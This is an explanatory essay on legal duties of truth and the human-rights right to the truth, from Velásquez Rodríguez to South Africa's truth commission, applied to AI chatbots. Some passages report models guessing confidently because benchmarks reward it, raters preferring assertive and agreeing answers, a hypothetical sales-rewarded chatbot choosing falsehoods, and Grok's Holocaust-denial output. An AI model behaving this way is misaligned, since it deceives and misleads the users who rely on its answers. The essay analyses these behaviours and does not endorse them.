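# Legal rights to truth as a foundation for AI honesty obligations

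## What a legal duty of truth is and how it could apply to an AI system

A legal duty of truth is an obligation, enforceable by a court or regulator, that concerns the truth of what one person tells another or withholds from them. Most legal systems attach such duties to particular relationships and occasions rather than forbidding falsehood in general. A seller owes some truth to a buyer, and a doctor to a patient. Under human rights law, a government whose agents made people disappear owes their families an account of what happened.

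These duties developed for human speakers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce fluent statements on almost any subject, and many people treat them as a source of facts. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. Some of what they read is false. Whether anyone legally owes them more truthful answers depends on which duty of truth is meant and whom it binds.

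### Rights and the duties behind them

A right to be told the truth means little unless we can name the person who has to tell it. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four things that lawyers mean by "a right", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as the privilege, the claim, the power and the immunity. Someone who finds a shell on the beach has a privilege to pick it up, meaning only that she has no duty to leave it. Nobody has to help her or keep it for her. A claim is stronger, because A has a claim against B exactly when B owes A a duty.

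A chatbot user's freedom to ask about anything is a privilege, which puts no one under a duty to answer truthfully. To be owed a truthful answer, the user needs a claim, meaning that someone else has a duty to answer truthfully. Enforcing the claim also requires a power, the legal ability to start proceedings, which the person with the claim does not always have. Under some consumer rules, for example, only a public agency can sue.

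Three different duties tend to travel under the name of honesty.

The *duty not to deceive* forbids causing someone to believe something one knows to be false. A man selling a used car breaches this duty if he tells the buyer that it has never been in a crash, when he straightened the bent frame himself. In *Derry v Peek* (1889) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knew it was false, did not believe it, or was reckless about whether it was true. A speaker who honestly believed the statement had a defence, even if the belief was foolish.

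A person can breach the *duty to take care* that what they say is true even if they believe it. For example, a surveyor might sincerely tell a buyer that a roof is sound without inspecting it, when the buyer relied on him to check. The House of Lords accepted in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) that a person with special skill can owe this duty to someone who reasonably relies on their answer. The claimant, an advertising agency, still lost because the bank that had vouched for a customer's finances did so expressly "without responsibility". Chatbots carry similar notices. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) collects several, including Google's warning that Gemini "may display inaccurate info, including about people". Later statutes in Britain and elsewhere restrict how far a business can rely on such a notice to avoid liability.

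The *duty of candour* is a duty to volunteer relevant information. For example, an estate agent who receives a higher offer for a client's house has to pass it on, even if the client hasn't asked. This duty is the least common of the three between strangers, and it usually rests on a relationship of trust or on a statute.

In practice, duties not to deceive overlap with duties of candour. A house seller who says that builders repaired the roof last spring, but leaves out that it leaked again in the autumn, has said nothing false. Courts commonly treat a half-truth like this as deception, even though the buyer is complaining about what the seller left out. Some consumer statutes go further and class certain omissions as misleading whatever the trader intended, so a rule against deception also requires some candour. Most of these rules also require the fact to be material, meaning that it matters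 enough to someone's decision that hiding or misstating it is a wrong.

None of the three is a duty of truthfulness, which would mean saying only what is true, whatever the speaker believes. Honesty means not asserting what one believes is false and not trying to create false beliefs. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) drew much the same distinction for AI systems. A villager who directs a walker to a bridge, unaware that it collapsed that morning, is honest but untruthful. If he believes the bridge is standing but says it has collapsed to keep walkers off his land, and it happens to have fallen, he is dishonest even though his statement is true. For a language model, truthfulness is the easier of the two to test, because anyone can check a sentence against the facts, while researchers do not agree on what it would mean for a model to believe something. Courts can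 avoid that difficulty by looking at what the company behind the model knew and intended.

### Five questions

The same five questions apply to every duty of truth, from a state's duty towards the families of the disappeared to an airline's towards its passengers:

1. Who owes the truth?
2. To whom?
3. About what?
4. What counts as a breach?
5. What is the remedy?

The surveyor owes his duty to the client who hired him, and perhaps to the bank that relies on his report when lending, but not to a neighbour who reads it out of curiosity. The duty covers the condition of the house, within the scope of the agreed inspection. He breaches it by doing less than a competent surveyor would have done, so he is not liable for a hidden defect that no competent surveyor would have found. The remedy is money, commonly the difference between what the buyer paid and what the house was worth. Changing any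 one of these details would change the nature of the duty. For example, if a false report were a breach however careful the inspection, surveyors would owe truthfulness rather than just reasonable care, and would charge for the risk.

### Who answers for a model's output

An AI model cannot be a defendant because it has no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties. It therefore owns nothing with which to pay damages. Evans and colleagues point out that companies lie less than they might partly because employees can be personally liable. Courts cannot hold an AI system liable in this way, so the law has to rely more on rules about indirect responsibility.

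Those rules could assign responsibility to the developer, the deployer or the user. Suppose a furniture shop puts a chatbot on its website. The developer is the company that built the underlying model, chose its training data and decided what the training would reward. The shop is the deployer because it offers the model to others in a service. It also wrote the chatbot's instructions and supplied the returns policy. The user may paste an answer into a leaflet and so become a speaker too. If the chatbot gives customers the wrong deadline for returns, the cause may be an old policy document, which is the shop's responsibility. The model may also have misread a correct document. In that case the developer had the better chance of preventing the error, though the shop might have found it with a few afternoons of testing.

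### Human rights and private companies

Human rights law contains the most explicit right to the truth, but the first of the five questions limits its use here, because the duties in human rights treaties are owed by the states that sign them. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, obliges its parties to secure the listed rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. A person misled by a company's chatbot ordinarily has no claim against the company under the Convention. At most, she can argue that the state failed to protect her. Wachter and colleagues looked for truth duties across EU law and found that the existing ones rarely apply to the private sector.

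Horizontal effect, the application of a human right between private parties and not only against the state, would change this. In its weak form, judges interpret ordinary private law in light of the right. In the 1958 *Lüth* case, for example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that civil courts had to weigh freedom of expression before forbidding a man's call to boycott a film. In its strong form, the right itself binds private parties. South Africa's 1996 constitution provides for this where the nature of the right, and of the duty it would impose, makes it suitable.

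If the right had strong horizontal effect, a person could sue a developer even if she had bought nothing from it and no statute covered chatbots. With weak horizontal effect, she would still need an existing claim, perhaps in negligence, and the right would only help her win it. Neither form would determine which subjects the right covers. In human rights law, the right to the truth concerns grave abuses, and very few questions people ask chatbots are about those.

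### How a model comes to output something false

How a false statement came about matters in law because the same statement may be deceptive, careless or no wrong at all.

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, from which it learns which strings of words are probable. Some of that text is wrong, and the model reproduces the errors. Evans and colleagues note that GPT-3, a model from 2020, would repeat the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The developer may not have known about the particular error, so the duty not to deceive hardly applies. The duty to take care might apply if the developer used sources that it had reason to distrust in a field such as medicine.

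Clean data would not cure the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model can be expected to hallucinate, that is, to state falsehoods as fact without anyone having designed it to, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their argument compares two tasks. One is to generate true statements. The other is to sort a half-and-half mixture of true and false statements into the right piles. A model can do the sorting as well, if one counts a statement as true whenever the model assigns it a high enough probability, so errors in sorting put a floor under errors in generating:

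error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. Both are small in the cases that matter. A birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and the usual training objective pushes δ down. Sorting valid statements from false ones goes badly where facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

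This floor applies to the base model, which the first stage of training produces, but not necessarily to the finished product. Kalai and colleagues observe that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else. That weakens the defence that falsehoods are unavoidable. A developer can reduce them by letting the system leave more questions unanswered, and the dispute over the duty to take care is then about how many unanswered questions it is reasonable to accept for fewer falsehoods.

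Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the usual tests favor guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model that always guesses outscores an equally capable one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for such answers. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Human raters may add to the problem. Wachter and colleagues cite early evidence that the people who grade answers during training prefer assertive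 answers and answers that agree with their existing views.

A developer that trains for such scores does so by choice, and since 2025 it has had a published account of the consequences. This seems to fall under the duty to take care. Candour is also at issue if the developer has measured how often its model fails on some subject and does not disclose the figure. A user who reads a general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes does not learn that it makes them about election deadlines. Calling the guessing deception would require showing more, for instance that the company knew users would take the confident tone for knowledge and wanted them to.

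Deliberate steering is the cause closest to an ordinary lie. It means training or instructing a model to pursue an aim other than the most accurate answer to the user's request. The furniture shop might instruct its chatbot to tell customers that a rival's sofas contain a banned chemical. If the shop knows this is false, it breaches the duty not to deceive as plainly as the man with the car did. Evans and colleagues describe a less obvious route, in which a system rewarded for sales picks whichever statements are most likely to produce one, so that no employee writes or even reads the falsehood. Whether that is deception or carelessness may depend on what the company noticed afterwards. An instruction to leave out a product's defects raises a question of candour, or of deception by half-truth if the chatbot seems to answer in full instead of openly declining to discuss them.

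### How often it happens

Error rates vary so much with the questions that a single figure would be misleading. For knowledge tests, the firm Artificial Analysis publishes a ranking that penalises wrong answers. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so about 12% of the model's answers were wrong, and in the remaining 9% or so it declined or answered only in part. When it lacked the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one more than half the time. For two versions of Google's Gemini 4, that share was 4%. The gap suggests that developers can largely control how often a model guesses. The questions are hard, however, because the firm removed those that models found easy.

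Everyday questions better reflect what users encounter. The consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots before the American elections of November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's story, reports that 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The second figure is more relevant to a court because it comes close to a test of materiality. Results also depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. If the differences hold up, a claimant in negligence could cite a competitor's product as proof that greater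 accuracy was possible.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a higher error rate from a study by Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study covered more than voting logistics, and it counted even a long answer with one error as a failure. It may be fairest to compare chatbots with whatever people would otherwise have used. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, cautioned that traditional search tools were never perfectly useful or neutral either.

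A claimant would also have to prove what the chatbot told her. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Someone who acted on a wrong answer and kept no copy may therefore find that the chatbot later answers correctly.

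## The Velásquez Rodríguez case and the right to know what happened

In human rights law, the right to the truth is the right of victims, their families and sometimes society to know what happened in grave abuses and who was responsible. The American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty that binds most Latin American states, does not mention this right. Judges derived it from other rights, beginning with Velásquez Rodríguez, the case of a student in Honduras.

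### A disappearance in Tegucigalpa

On the afternoon of 12 September 1981, several heavily armed men in civilian clothes kidnapped Manfredo Velásquez from a car park in central Tegucigalpa. They drove a white Ford without licence plates. Velásquez was 35, married with children, and studying economics. The police and the armed forces denied holding him. His family and their supporters brought two criminal complaints and three habeas corpus petitions, which ask a judge to make the authorities produce a prisoner, but none of these led to him.

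The case reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights five years later. In *Case of Velásquez-Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the court found that between 100 and 150 people had disappeared in Honduras from 1981 to 1984, and that officials had carried out or tolerated the disappearances. Officials routinely denied knowing where the victims were, even those who later reappeared in their custody.

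Proving any of this was difficult because the government controlled most of the evidence. The government suggested that Velásquez had joined a guerrilla group, but supported this only with a mayor's letter that repeated rumours. In January 1988 gunmen killed one man who had testified before the court and another whom it had summoned. The judges adjusted the rules of proof because a state controls the means of checking what happens on its territory. They reasoned that they could treat a state's silence or evasive answers as an admission unless the rest of the evidence pointed the other way.

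### From investigating to informing

The court started from Article 1(1) of the Convention, in which states promise to "respect" the listed rights and to "ensure" them. A state respects the right to life by not killing people unlawfully. To ensure that right, it also has to organise its police, courts and ministries so that they protect people. The judges concluded that states must try to prevent violations, investigate those that occur, punish the people responsible and compensate the victims. Honduras would therefore have breached the Convention by failing to investigate even if nobody had proved that its agents were the kidnappers.

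The court accepted that a state does not breach its duty merely because an honest investigation fails. But the state must make a serious attempt to investigate and cannot leave the family to find the evidence. Honduras had let the armed forces investigate an accusation against themselves, and had often asked relatives for conclusive proof.

The judges set out the duty to inform relatives in a short passage near the end of this reasoning. They held that the duty to investigate lasts as long as the disappeared person's fate is uncertain. Even if the law prevented anyone from being punished, they said, the state would have to use the means at its disposal to tell the relatives what had happened to the victims and, if they were dead, where their remains were.

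This means the family is owed an answer whether or not a trial is possible. If a suspect dies or the time limit for prosecution expires, a mother still needs to know where her son is buried. The state also has a duty to be candid, which passes from one government to the next and doesn't depend on what any particular official intended.

Velásquez's wife, Emma Guzmán, asked for a dozen measures, including a truthful public report on all the disappeared. The government answered that it owed compensation "and nothing more". The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on compensation in a separate judgment, *Velásquez Rodríguez Case* (1989). It awarded the family 750,000 lempiras, a third for their suffering and the rest for lost earnings, and gave the state 90 days to begin paying. The court did not order the report. It declared that the duty to investigate, set out in its earlier reasoning,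 would continue until Honduras had fully carried it out, but it set no deadline for finding Velásquez.

### Amnesties and missing archives

Peru tried to remove the duty by legislation. On 3 November 1991, six masked gunmen burst into a neighbours' fundraiser for building repairs in the Barrios Altos district of Lima. They made the guests lie on the floor, killed 15 and seriously injured four. The gunmen belonged to the Colina Group, a death squad of army intelligence agents. When a judge, Antonia Saquicuray, opened a formal investigation in 1995, Congress passed an amnesty early one June morning, without announcing or debating the bill beforehand. Saquicuray refused to apply it, so Congress passed another law forbidding judges to review the amnesty.

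A new Peruvian government had accepted responsibility for the massacre by the time the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided *Case of Barrios Altos v. Peru* (2001). The court held that amnesties for torture, extrajudicial killing and forced disappearance were inadmissible, and that Peru's two amnesty laws had no legal effect. It ordered Peru to investigate the massacre, publish the results and punish those responsible.

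The judges were more cautious about the right to the truth. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which brings cases to the court, had argued that the right rested partly on Article 13 of the Convention, which protects the freedom to seek and receive information. The court held that in this case the right formed part of the victims' rights to a hearing and to judicial protection. Peru had already admitted violating those rights, so the judges made no separate finding on the right to the truth.

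Article 13 became more important when relatives needed records held by the state. In the early 1970s the Brazilian army crushed a small guerrilla movement in the Araguaia region, and more than 60 people disappeared. In 1982, 22 relatives sued the state to learn where the bodies were and to obtain an official report on the campaign. Government lawyers told the Brazilian court in 1999 that there was no evidence the report had ever existed. In 2003 a judge gave the state 120 days to produce everything it had on the military operations. The state appealed repeatedly and in 2009 handed over about 21,000 pages.

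In *Gomes Lund v. Brazil* (2010), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot simply answer that it has no records, but must show how it searched for them. Brazil had not done so, and the court found that it had violated the relatives' right to seek and receive information. The judges added that states must inform society, as well as the families, of everything that happened in such cases.

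*Inter-American Court Issues Groundbreaking Ruling on Right to Truth and Information* describes the ruling as the first in which the court based an enforceable right to the truth on Article 13. Its publisher, Justice Initiative, is a legal advocacy group that had argued for this result, but the change did have practical consequences. Under Article 13, a person can ask for state-held information without proving a personal interest in it. This allows a historian or a neighbour to make a request, whereas normally a relative would have to be the one to claim a court hearing.

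### State secrecy

Article 13 also allows restrictions, for example to protect national security. A government that has committed abuses has a reason to use them. In *Gomes Lund* the judges held that a state cannot invoke official secrecy to keep information from the authorities investigating a human rights violation. They also held that the institution accused of the abuse cannot have the final say on whether a document is secret or exists. Other restrictions must have a basis in law, serve a permitted aim and go no further than necessary, and the state must justify them.

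In a parallel case, a Brazilian court had ordered the state to show the files to prosecutors and defence ministry representatives at a closed hearing. The Inter-American Court found that this would not satisfy Article 13, because the families would have no access to them.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with state secrecy in a case about the CIA. On 31 December 2003 Khaled El-Masri, a German, travelled by bus from his home in Ulm to Macedonia. According to Justice Initiative's *El-Masri v. Macedonia*, Macedonian agents took him off the bus, accused him of belonging to Al-Qaida and held him for 23 days without charge. They then handed him to a CIA team, which flew him to Kabul, where he spent four months in detention. He had been mistaken for someone else. Macedonia officially maintained that he had stayed in a hotel as a tourist and left the country freely. American judges dismissed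 his lawsuit against the CIA's former director because hearing it would have exposed state secrets.

In *El-Masri v. The Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (December 2012), 17 judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found Macedonia responsible for El-Masri's torture and secret detention. They noted that governments had often used the concept of state secrets to obstruct the search for the truth. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Extraordinary rendition gets to Strasbourg* (2012), most of the judges stressed that the truth mattered to other victims and the general public as well as to El-Masri. The court awarded him 60,000 euros. Because the United States is not a party to the European Convention, the court could not order it to disclose anything, and the US agency that knew most about his detention owed him no account under that treaty.

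### A separate right or part of other rights

Lawyers disagree about whether the right to the truth is a separate right or only a label for what older rights already require. The answer affects who can claim the right and whether a state can limit it.

The 2006 *Study on the right to the truth* by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) traces the right to the law of war, where a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions recognises that families have a right to know the fate of their relatives. UN and regional bodies later applied it to disappearances under military governments, and then to torture and extrajudicial killings. According to the study, the right now covers the circumstances of the abuse, the reasons for it and the identity of those who took part.

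OHCHR argued that states should never be able to limit the right to the truth. States can restrict freedom of information for reasons such as national security, so they could restrict the right to the truth too if it were only a branch of that freedom. But they can never suspend the ban on torture, and many courts had treated a refusal to tell relatives about a disappeared person as torture or ill-treatment. The study was a recommendation rather than law, however, and only 11 states had sent OHCHR their views.

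A treaty settled part of the question later that year. Article 24(2) of the International Convention for the Protection of All Persons from Enforced Disappearance gives each victim "the right to know the truth" about how the disappearance happened, what investigators have done and found, and what became of the missing person. Its definition of a victim includes anyone directly harmed by a disappearance, so relatives can rely on it. But fewer than half of the UN's members have joined the treaty. The article also covers only disappearances, so it would not have helped the families in Barrios Altos, who knew where the victims had died but not who had sent the gunmen.

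Beyond that treaty, the right's legal status is less certain. In *The right to the truth in international law: fact or fiction?* (2006), the international lawyer Yasmin Naqvi compared the claims made for the right with what states and courts actually did, and placed it somewhere between a good argument and a clear legal rule. Sceptics can still explain most of the judgments as violations of older rights, since Honduras failed to investigate, Peru denied the victims a hearing, and Brazil withheld information.

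The judges in El-Masri's case divided in much the same way. In a separate opinion in *Case of El-Masri v. "The Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia"*, two of them, Casadevall and López Guerra (2012), thought it unnecessary to analyse a right to the truth as distinct from the established duty to investigate ill-treatment. In another opinion, four judges, Tulkens, Spielmann and colleagues (2012), wanted the court to hold expressly that Macedonia had denied El-Masri the right to the truth, because he had had no effective remedy. They would have based that holding on the European Convention's article on remedies, so even the right's supporters attached it to an existing provision.

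In 2010 the UN's Working Group on Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances proposed a middle position. It considered the relatives' right to know a disappeared person's fate and whereabouts absolute, but accepted that states might sometimes disclose less about the circumstances, for example to help reconciliation after a conflict. It also noted continuing controversy over whether to publish perpetrators' names. This version is narrower than OHCHR's but easier to defend, because the absolute part is close to what the court required of Honduras in 1988.

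Naming perpetrators also affects people who have had no trial. OHCHR acknowledged that a truth commission could damage someone's reputation without the safeguards of a criminal court. In Argentina, the office that kept the archives on the disappeared let people add their own version of events if the records affected their reputation.

### Lies by the state

Honduras and Macedonia gave false accounts, which goes further than staying silent. Some lawyers argue that such a lie can itself violate human rights, in addition to hiding another violation.

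The argument rests largely on the lie's effect on the family. In 1983 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a global treaty on civil and political rights, considered a complaint from the mother of Elena Quinteros, whom Uruguayan soldiers had seized in the grounds of the Venezuelan embassy. It found that Uruguay had violated the mother's own rights by causing her the anguish of not knowing what had happened to her daughter. According to OHCHR, Bosnia's Human Rights Chamber similarly found that, after the Srebrenica massacre of 1995, the Bosnian Serb authorities breached the ban on ill-treatment and the right to private and family life by failing to tell families about their missing relatives.

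Strictly speaking, these rulings concern withheld information, but a false denial usually makes the harm worse, because relatives who believe it may stop searching or search in the wrong country. A false denial can also defeat a habeas corpus petition, since a judge cannot free a prisoner whom every official denies holding.

An official lie about an atrocity doesn't always violate the rights of the victims' families. In 1940 the Soviet secret police killed thousands of Polish prisoners at Katyn and elsewhere, and the Soviet Union blamed Germany until 1990. A chamber of the European Court held in 2012 that Russia's later treatment of some of the relatives was inhuman, partly because its courts had avoided acknowledging the killings. The court's Grand Chamber reversed that finding in 2013. It reasoned that the deaths were already an established historical fact when Russia joined the European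 Convention in 1998, so the relatives no longer faced the uncertainty that makes a disappearance a continuing torment. On this reasoning, the law protects the family's need to know rather than the accuracy of the historical record.

### The Hillsborough law

Most official falsehoods concern events that human rights courts would not class as grave abuses. Britain's proposed "Hillsborough law" is meant to cover more of them. It is named after the football stadium in Sheffield where a crush on 15 April 1989 fatally injured 97 Liverpool supporters. The police commander claimed that supporters had forced open a gate, when he had ordered it opened himself. The police force later altered officers' statements, in many cases removing criticism of the police.

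The existing law proved inadequate. In 2021 two retired officers and the force's former solicitor stood trial over the altered statements. The judge stopped the trial because the force had prepared the statements for an inquiry without statutory powers. In his view, changing them could not amount to perverting the course of public justice, whatever the motive.

The government introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill in September 2025 to close such gaps. As introduced, it would require public authorities and officials to give inquiries and inquests the relevant information they hold, even if nobody has requested it. Deliberately or recklessly failing to do so would be a crime. The bill would also make it an offence for an official to mislead the public intentionally or recklessly, if the conduct was seriously improper.

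Secrecy was again the most disputed issue. Ministers proposed an amendment that would have given the heads of the intelligence agencies control over what their officers disclosed to inquiries. Bereaved families objected, and in January 2026 the government postponed the bill's next debate in the House of Commons.

The bill covers far more subjects than the right to the truth does, from hospital deaths to building fires. It can do this without being too vague because it specifies who has to speak and when, and attaches a penalty to named individuals. Human rights courts have had to infer all of that from a promise to "ensure" rights. A parliament that wanted a duty of candour for AI developers could use the same method, for instance by requiring them to tell accident investigators about known faults.

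### Official chatbots and private ones

The judgments and the 2006 study deal with human officials and their files, so applying them to AI requires some inference. The UN working group published a study of new technologies and disappearances in 2023, but it mainly covered surveillance and tools for finding missing people rather than whether what an AI system tells a family is true.

Suppose a justice ministry sets up a chatbot to answer questions about the archive of a former dictatorship. A woman asks what happened to her father, and the chatbot replies that there is no record of his arrest. Under *Gomes Lund*, that answer is not enough by itself. The ministry must be able to show what the system searched and whether anyone had scanned the relevant boxes. An unsupervised chatbot would also not meet the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' requirements that qualified officials take responsibility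 for such requests and that an independent body review refusals.

The ministry could not avoid responsibility by blaming its software supplier, because the state owes the duty. The court made clear in 1988 that a state's responsibility does not depend on anyone's intention, so a hallucination could count against the state even though nobody meant to mislead the woman. One wrong answer would probably not be a breach, because the duty to investigate requires serious effort rather than a perfect result. The ministry would have a reasonable defence if it checked answers about individuals and corrected this one quickly, but a much weaker one if it knew that the chatbot sometimes invented burial places and left it running.

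The ministry may also have good reasons to withhold something, such as the address of a living witness. It can make an open refusal by having the chatbot decline to give the address and state the reason. It would be silent withholding if the ministry told the chatbot to omit every file about a particular regiment while appearing to answer in full. The woman could not challenge that decision, because she would not know about it.

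If she put the same question to a private company's chatbot, the right to the truth would give her no claim against the company, however grave the subject. In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection. The Paris prosecutor's office added the statement to an existing criminal investigation. The French statute that makes Holocaust denial a crime does not oblige a company to give survivors a true account.

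Private companies can still hold evidence that families need. In 2017 YouTube's automated moderation removed thousands of videos of the war in Syria, including footage that human rights groups were collecting as evidence. The Velásquez Rodríguez judgment requires states to investigate grave abuses by private people as well as by officials. To investigate properly, a state might have to compel a platform to hand over footage or an AI developer to preserve a suspect's chatbot conversations. National law would then require the company to give the material to investigators, but the family's claim to an explanation would still be against the state.

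### The five questions

1. **Who owes the truth?** The state does, even if the officials responsible have left and a different government is in power.
2. **To whom?** Victims and their relatives have the firmest claim. Courts and UN bodies often add society as a whole, but a member of the public usually has to rely on a right of access to information.
3. **About what?** The right covers grave abuses such as disappearance, torture and extrajudicial killing. The victim's fate and whereabouts are at its centre, and the extent of the duty to name those responsible is less settled.
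4. **What counts as a breach?** The state breaches the duty if it does not investigate seriously, keeps the findings from the family, or claims to have no records without showing that it looked. Nobody has to prove an intention to deceive.
5. **What is the remedy?** An international court can declare a violation, award compensation and order the state to investigate and publish what it finds. It depends on that same state to carry out the order.

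## South Africa's truth commission and disclosure in exchange for amnesty

Peru gave the Barrios Altos gunmen amnesty without requiring anything in return. South Africa made amnesty conditional after apartheid, its system of white minority rule, ended in 1994. People who had killed or tortured for political reasons could escape punishment if they disclosed everything relevant about what they had done. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC) ran the scheme. Truth commissions are temporary official bodies that investigate past abuses and publish a report, and few besides the TRC have had the power to grant amnesty.

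Offering amnesty in exchange for disclosure addressed a problem that the Inter-American judgments do not solve. A court can order a state to tell a family where their son's body is, but sometimes only the men who buried him know.

### From application to amnesty

Parliament set the terms for amnesty in the *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act* (1995). People on both sides of the conflict could apply, including security policemen and guerrillas from the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that won the 1994 election.

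Applicants had 12 months to send in a form, though the government later extended the deadline. A committee chaired by a judge then investigated in confidence. If the act had no political objective, the committee could refuse the application without a hearing. If the act did seem political and was a "gross violation", meaning killing, abduction, torture or severe ill-treatment, the committee had to hold a hearing, normally in public. It had to tell the victims, and anyone the application implicated, when and where the hearing would take place, and they could attend and give evidence.

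The committee could grant amnesty only if the act had a political objective and the applicant had made "a full disclosure of all relevant facts". To judge the objective, it considered the applicant's motive and orders, the gravity of the act, and whether it was proportionate to the aim. People who had acted out of personal spite did not qualify. Applicants did not have to show remorse, so a policeman could describe a murder without regret and go free. He risked refusal if he concealed the role of the officer who gave the order, even if he apologised.

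Amnesty ended both criminal and civil liability. A successful applicant who was in prison was released, and the victims could no longer sue him or the state that had employed him. In return, the committee published his full name and offence in the official gazette. If the application failed, prosecutors could charge him and victims could sue.

The TRC's November 2000 tally listed 7,112 amnesty applications, of which 849 had succeeded and 5,392 had failed. These figures make the amnesty committee look stricter than it was, because many applicants were prisoners whose crimes had no evident political purpose. The committee was also still deciding cases.

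The TRC could also compel answers from people who had not applied for amnesty. After consulting the prosecuting authorities, it could order a witness to answer even if the answer incriminated him. Prosecutors could not then use the answer, or any evidence it led them to, against him, except on a charge such as perjury.

### The families' challenge

Some of the people the bargain was supposed to help went to court to stop it. They included relatives of Steve Biko, an activist who died in police custody in 1977, and of Griffiths Mxenge, a lawyer whom a police death squad killed in 1981. They argued that amnesty took away their constitutional right to have a court decide their claims. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission later wrote in *Legal Challenges*, a chapter of its report, that the case threatened the amnesty committee's existence.

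In *Azanian Peoples Organisation (AZAPO) and others v. President of the Republic* (1996), the Constitutional Court of South Africa agreed that amnesty wiped out fundamental rights, but upheld it on a fairly narrow legal ground. The interim constitution ended with a passage stating that "amnesty shall be granted" for political offences, so Parliament had to provide for it in some form.

The court's deputy president, Ismail Mahomed, also defended the bargain on practical grounds. The security forces had worked in secret, records were hard to obtain, and many witnesses were dead or unwilling to talk. Without amnesty, he reasoned, families would often have a right to prosecution in theory but too little evidence to win a conviction, and they would still not know what had happened. The perpetrators knew, but without amnesty they had no reason to tell. He added that the old government might never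 have agreed to give up power if its members had expected to face trial.

The families' lawyers also relied on the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to prosecute certain war crimes. Mahomed doubted that the conventions applied to the conflict. He also distinguished an amnesty that former enemies had negotiated from one that a government grants itself to cover up its own crimes. The Inter-American Court rejected amnesties for grave abuses in *Barrios Altos* five years later, but Peru's government had granted itself that amnesty, so the two rulings conflict less than they appear to.

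### What the families received

Critics of the TRC say that it gave up justice to get truth. The Mxenge family's experience suggests that it sometimes gave up too much. Dirk Coetzee, the death squad's former commander, had described Mxenge's murder to a newspaper in 1989. A court convicted him and two others of the murder in May 1997, and the committee granted them amnesty that August, before the judge had sentenced them. By then the family knew much of what the amnesty was meant to reveal.

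Biko's family received neither the truth about his death nor justice for it. In 1999 the committee refused amnesty to the former policemen who had interrogated him, because it did not believe their account of a scuffle. Under the amnesty bargain they should have faced trial, but in 2003 the authorities announced that they would not prosecute the men.

Reparations were a further grievance. Amnesty also ended civil claims, so victims depended on the state for compensation. In 2003 the government decided to pay each victim identified by the TRC 30,000 rand, far less than the TRC had recommended. The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani objected more broadly that the commission, by focusing on killing and torture, left out the forced removals and pass laws that had harmed millions of people. Most of apartheid had been legal, so nobody needed amnesty for those parts of it, and offering amnesty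 could not bring out the truth about them.

### The prosecutions that did not follow

The TRC passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, and very few reached a court. One of the referred cases concerned the Cradock Four, activists whom security police murdered in 1985. The TRC's amnesty committee refused amnesty to six former officers in 1999. None of the six stood trial for the murders, and all have since died.

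In 2025 relatives of victims sued the government over the delays, and President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry under a retired judge, Sisi Khampepe, into whether politicians had blocked the prosecutions. The inquiry can compel witnesses and documents, and search premises with a judge's warrant, according to Daily Maverick's *Khampepe Commission Connects Old Political Interference to Today's Criminal Justice Crisis* (2026). In August 2026 the Constitutional Court dismissed an application by two former presidents, Thabo Mbeki and Jacob Zuma, to have Khampepe removed, as Thamm reports in *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe* (2026).

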